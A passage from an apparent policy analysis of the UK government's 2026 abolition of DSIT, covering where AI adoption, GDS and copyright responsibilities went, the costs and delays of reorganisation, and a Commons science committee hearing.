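This was 12 weeks after the reorganisation, and the subject was already well known. In March the government had stopped favouring a plan to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out, but it had not chosen an alternative. British companies training models still needed an answer, as did musicians whose songs they wanted to use. When DSIT existed, it was responsible for both AI policy and the Intellectual Property Office, so the technology secretary would have been the natural person to ask.

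As Hillman points out, any way of dividing the government creates boundaries, and none of them is perfect. DSIT had boundaries too, since the health department ran the NHS and the Treasury controlled the money. But a boundary does more harm when people have to cross it every week. People will have to cross the one between the Taskforce and GDS that often, because nearly every attempt to spread an AI tool involves both adoption policy and the tool itself.

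Companies also have to work across these boundaries. Coldicutt said that people who work on technology policy would "need to speak with three times as many people as they did before". Computer Weekly reported that Tom Hollywood of DGA Group, a consultancy, expected slower policymaking and said the technology industry could only read the change as a sign that ministers were giving it lower priority. The October Budget's extra money for AI security and British technology firms is good evidence that ministers have not lowered the industry's priority. Slower policymaking is more plausible, but consultants and lobbyists earn their living partly by knowing whom to call, so a reorganisation disrupts their work more than most people's.

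Dunlop advised Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities if he wanted the structure to last. She did not want him to reverse the decision, writing, "It is done now". The three secretaries of state could easily clarify responsibilities by publishing a single list with one named minister for every AI subject, including copyright.

### What happened when GDS was at the centre

GDS, which spent 13 years in the Cabinet Office, is the best test of whether the centre can make departments act, but Ball and Dunlop draw opposite lessons from it. Ball writes that GDS had considerable early success in putting public services online because it had the "muscle of the Cabinet Office" behind it and could force reluctant departments to go along. Dunlop writes that GDS struggled to transform government from the Cabinet Office, so she sees no reason to think that being there will make AI adoption easier.

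Both are probably right, because Ball is describing the early years. Being close to the Prime Minister was not enough, since the 2021 review still called for a stronger centre. A central location seems to help when a unit also has senior support and some way to make departments comply, but much less when it loses them.

The science committee's June 2026 report on digital government said the Cabinet Office, not DSIT, should have housed the "digital centre" that Starmer created in 2024, because every department now depends on digital technology. But the committee thought it unrealistic to move everything back at that stage of the Parliament, Trendall reports. It recommended giving GDS clear political and technical leadership within DSIT.

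Seven weeks later Burnham moved GDS anyway, to DCMS. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had made a good argument, which supports putting the people responsible for AI adoption in the Cabinet Office. By the same reasoning, GDS should have gone with them, because it sets digital standards for every department. Civil Service World's *Digital disruption* (2026) calls the abolition of DSIT "baffling" from the point of view of digital transformation, and the separation of GDS from the people responsible for AI adoption is the hardest part to explain.

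Thomas's rule partly justifies keeping GDS out of the centre. GDS mostly builds and runs things, and moving such a large organisation into the centre would have enlarged it when Burnham wanted it smaller. But the rule does not justify keeping out the teams that set strategy and standards. Burnham could have moved those teams to the OPMC and left the rest of GDS in DCMS. That would have recreated the 2021 split, which had problems, but it would have given the Taskforce a practical way to influence departments.

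### What reorganisations cost

Peers worried most about lost time. Lord Tarassenko, who belongs to no party, said that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, and that "12 months is an eternity in AI", equal to three generations of the most advanced models. He asked Anderson to ensure that AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit would not lose momentum in what he called an "unnecessary transition period". Another peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time", City AM reported. Plunkett feared that the digital teams would lose 18 months.

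Nobody can check these estimates yet, but the 2024 transfer is a useful guide. It was simpler and was still due to take more than ten months. The science committee found that the resulting delays, together with changing priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plan. It did not separate the two causes, so the transfer may be only partly to blame. Still, the finding is believable because the government published the plan in January 2025, when the teams that had to carry it out were still waiting for their budgets and staff to move.

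The new transfer had a similar effect on DCMS. In September its interim chart still showed separate chief operating officers for the two former departments, and the DSIT post was vacant. Several corporate teams, including analysis and communications, had labels for both. Delays in these teams affect everyone else, since a specialist who cannot get access to the right files may lose weeks of work.

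AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, the bodies Tarassenko asked about, have probably suffered less from the delay. Both could move as complete teams, and Narayan remained their minister. The October Budget also gave both more money. The delay has been worse for subjects such as copyright, where several departments have to agree on who is in charge.

The cost in money is harder to estimate. Dunlop, citing a 2019 study by her institute, says reorganisations can cost "hundreds of millions of pounds". Some of this goes on obvious items, such as new computer systems, and some goes on pay. Departments have different pay scales, so two officials who do the same job may earn different salaries after a merger, and the usual solution is to raise the lower one. Lost working time is the least visible expense. If 3,000 officials each lost a fortnight to the change, the government would lose well over a hundred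 years of one person's work.

Dunlop's "hundreds of millions" would be at least £200 million, more than the £180 million that the October Budget added for AISI and the Sovereign AI Fund together. But Dunlop was describing what reorganisations can cost in general, and this one may cost less. The government does not appear to have published its own estimate. It would be easier to judge whether the change was worthwhile if ministers told Parliament its expected costs and benefits.

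Earlier reorganisations give little reason for optimism. In 2010 the Institute for Government found that they were "usually poorly managed" and "always costly", as Hillman recalls. It recommended keeping them separate from ministerial reshuffles and waiting for Parliament to approve the large ones. Burnham did neither. A vote in September would have delayed the Taskforce by only a few weeks, since its director general did not start until August. Before closing DSIT, ministers would also have had to explain where copyright and the other unsettled subjects were going.

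Hillman thinks structures matter less than the people in charge. He would ask whether ministers understand their subject, which Cabinet committees they sit on, and whether No. 10 and the Treasury listen to them. Narayan does well on the first question. Dom Hallas, who runs the lobby group Startup Coalition, called the abolition "clearly a bad thing" but said Narayan understood start-ups "better than anyone in government". The AI Cabinet committee that Burnham announced in November could help with the other two, if Narayan sits on it and the Treasury takes its decisions seriously. Relying on the minister's knowledge is also a weakness of the new arrangement, because it would work much less well under someone who knew little about AI.

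### The hearing of 15 September

MPs examined the decision in detail for the first time on 15 September, when the science committee heard from six outside witnesses. According to the committee's notice, members would ask what splitting DSIT's work meant for each area and would probably cover the Taskforce and UKRI.

| Field | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Think tanks | Simon Kaye of Re:State; Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government |
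| Science | Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering; Sir Paul Nurse of the Royal Society |
| Technology | Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute; Dom Hallas of Startup Coalition |

The choice of witnesses was fairly balanced. Thomas had publicly supported the new centre, while Hallas had opposed closing DSIT. Gilbert had run the AI incubator before it moved to DSIT. No minister or official appeared, so MPs could not ask the government to respond to the witnesses' evidence at the session. The committee published the transcripts on 24 September, but its publications page lists no report or recommendations from it.

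The Commons was also due to narrow the committee's remit on 14 September, the day before the hearing, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Under its new name, the Science and Technology Committee, it formally examines only the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Onwurah had received assurances that the committee's work would continue.
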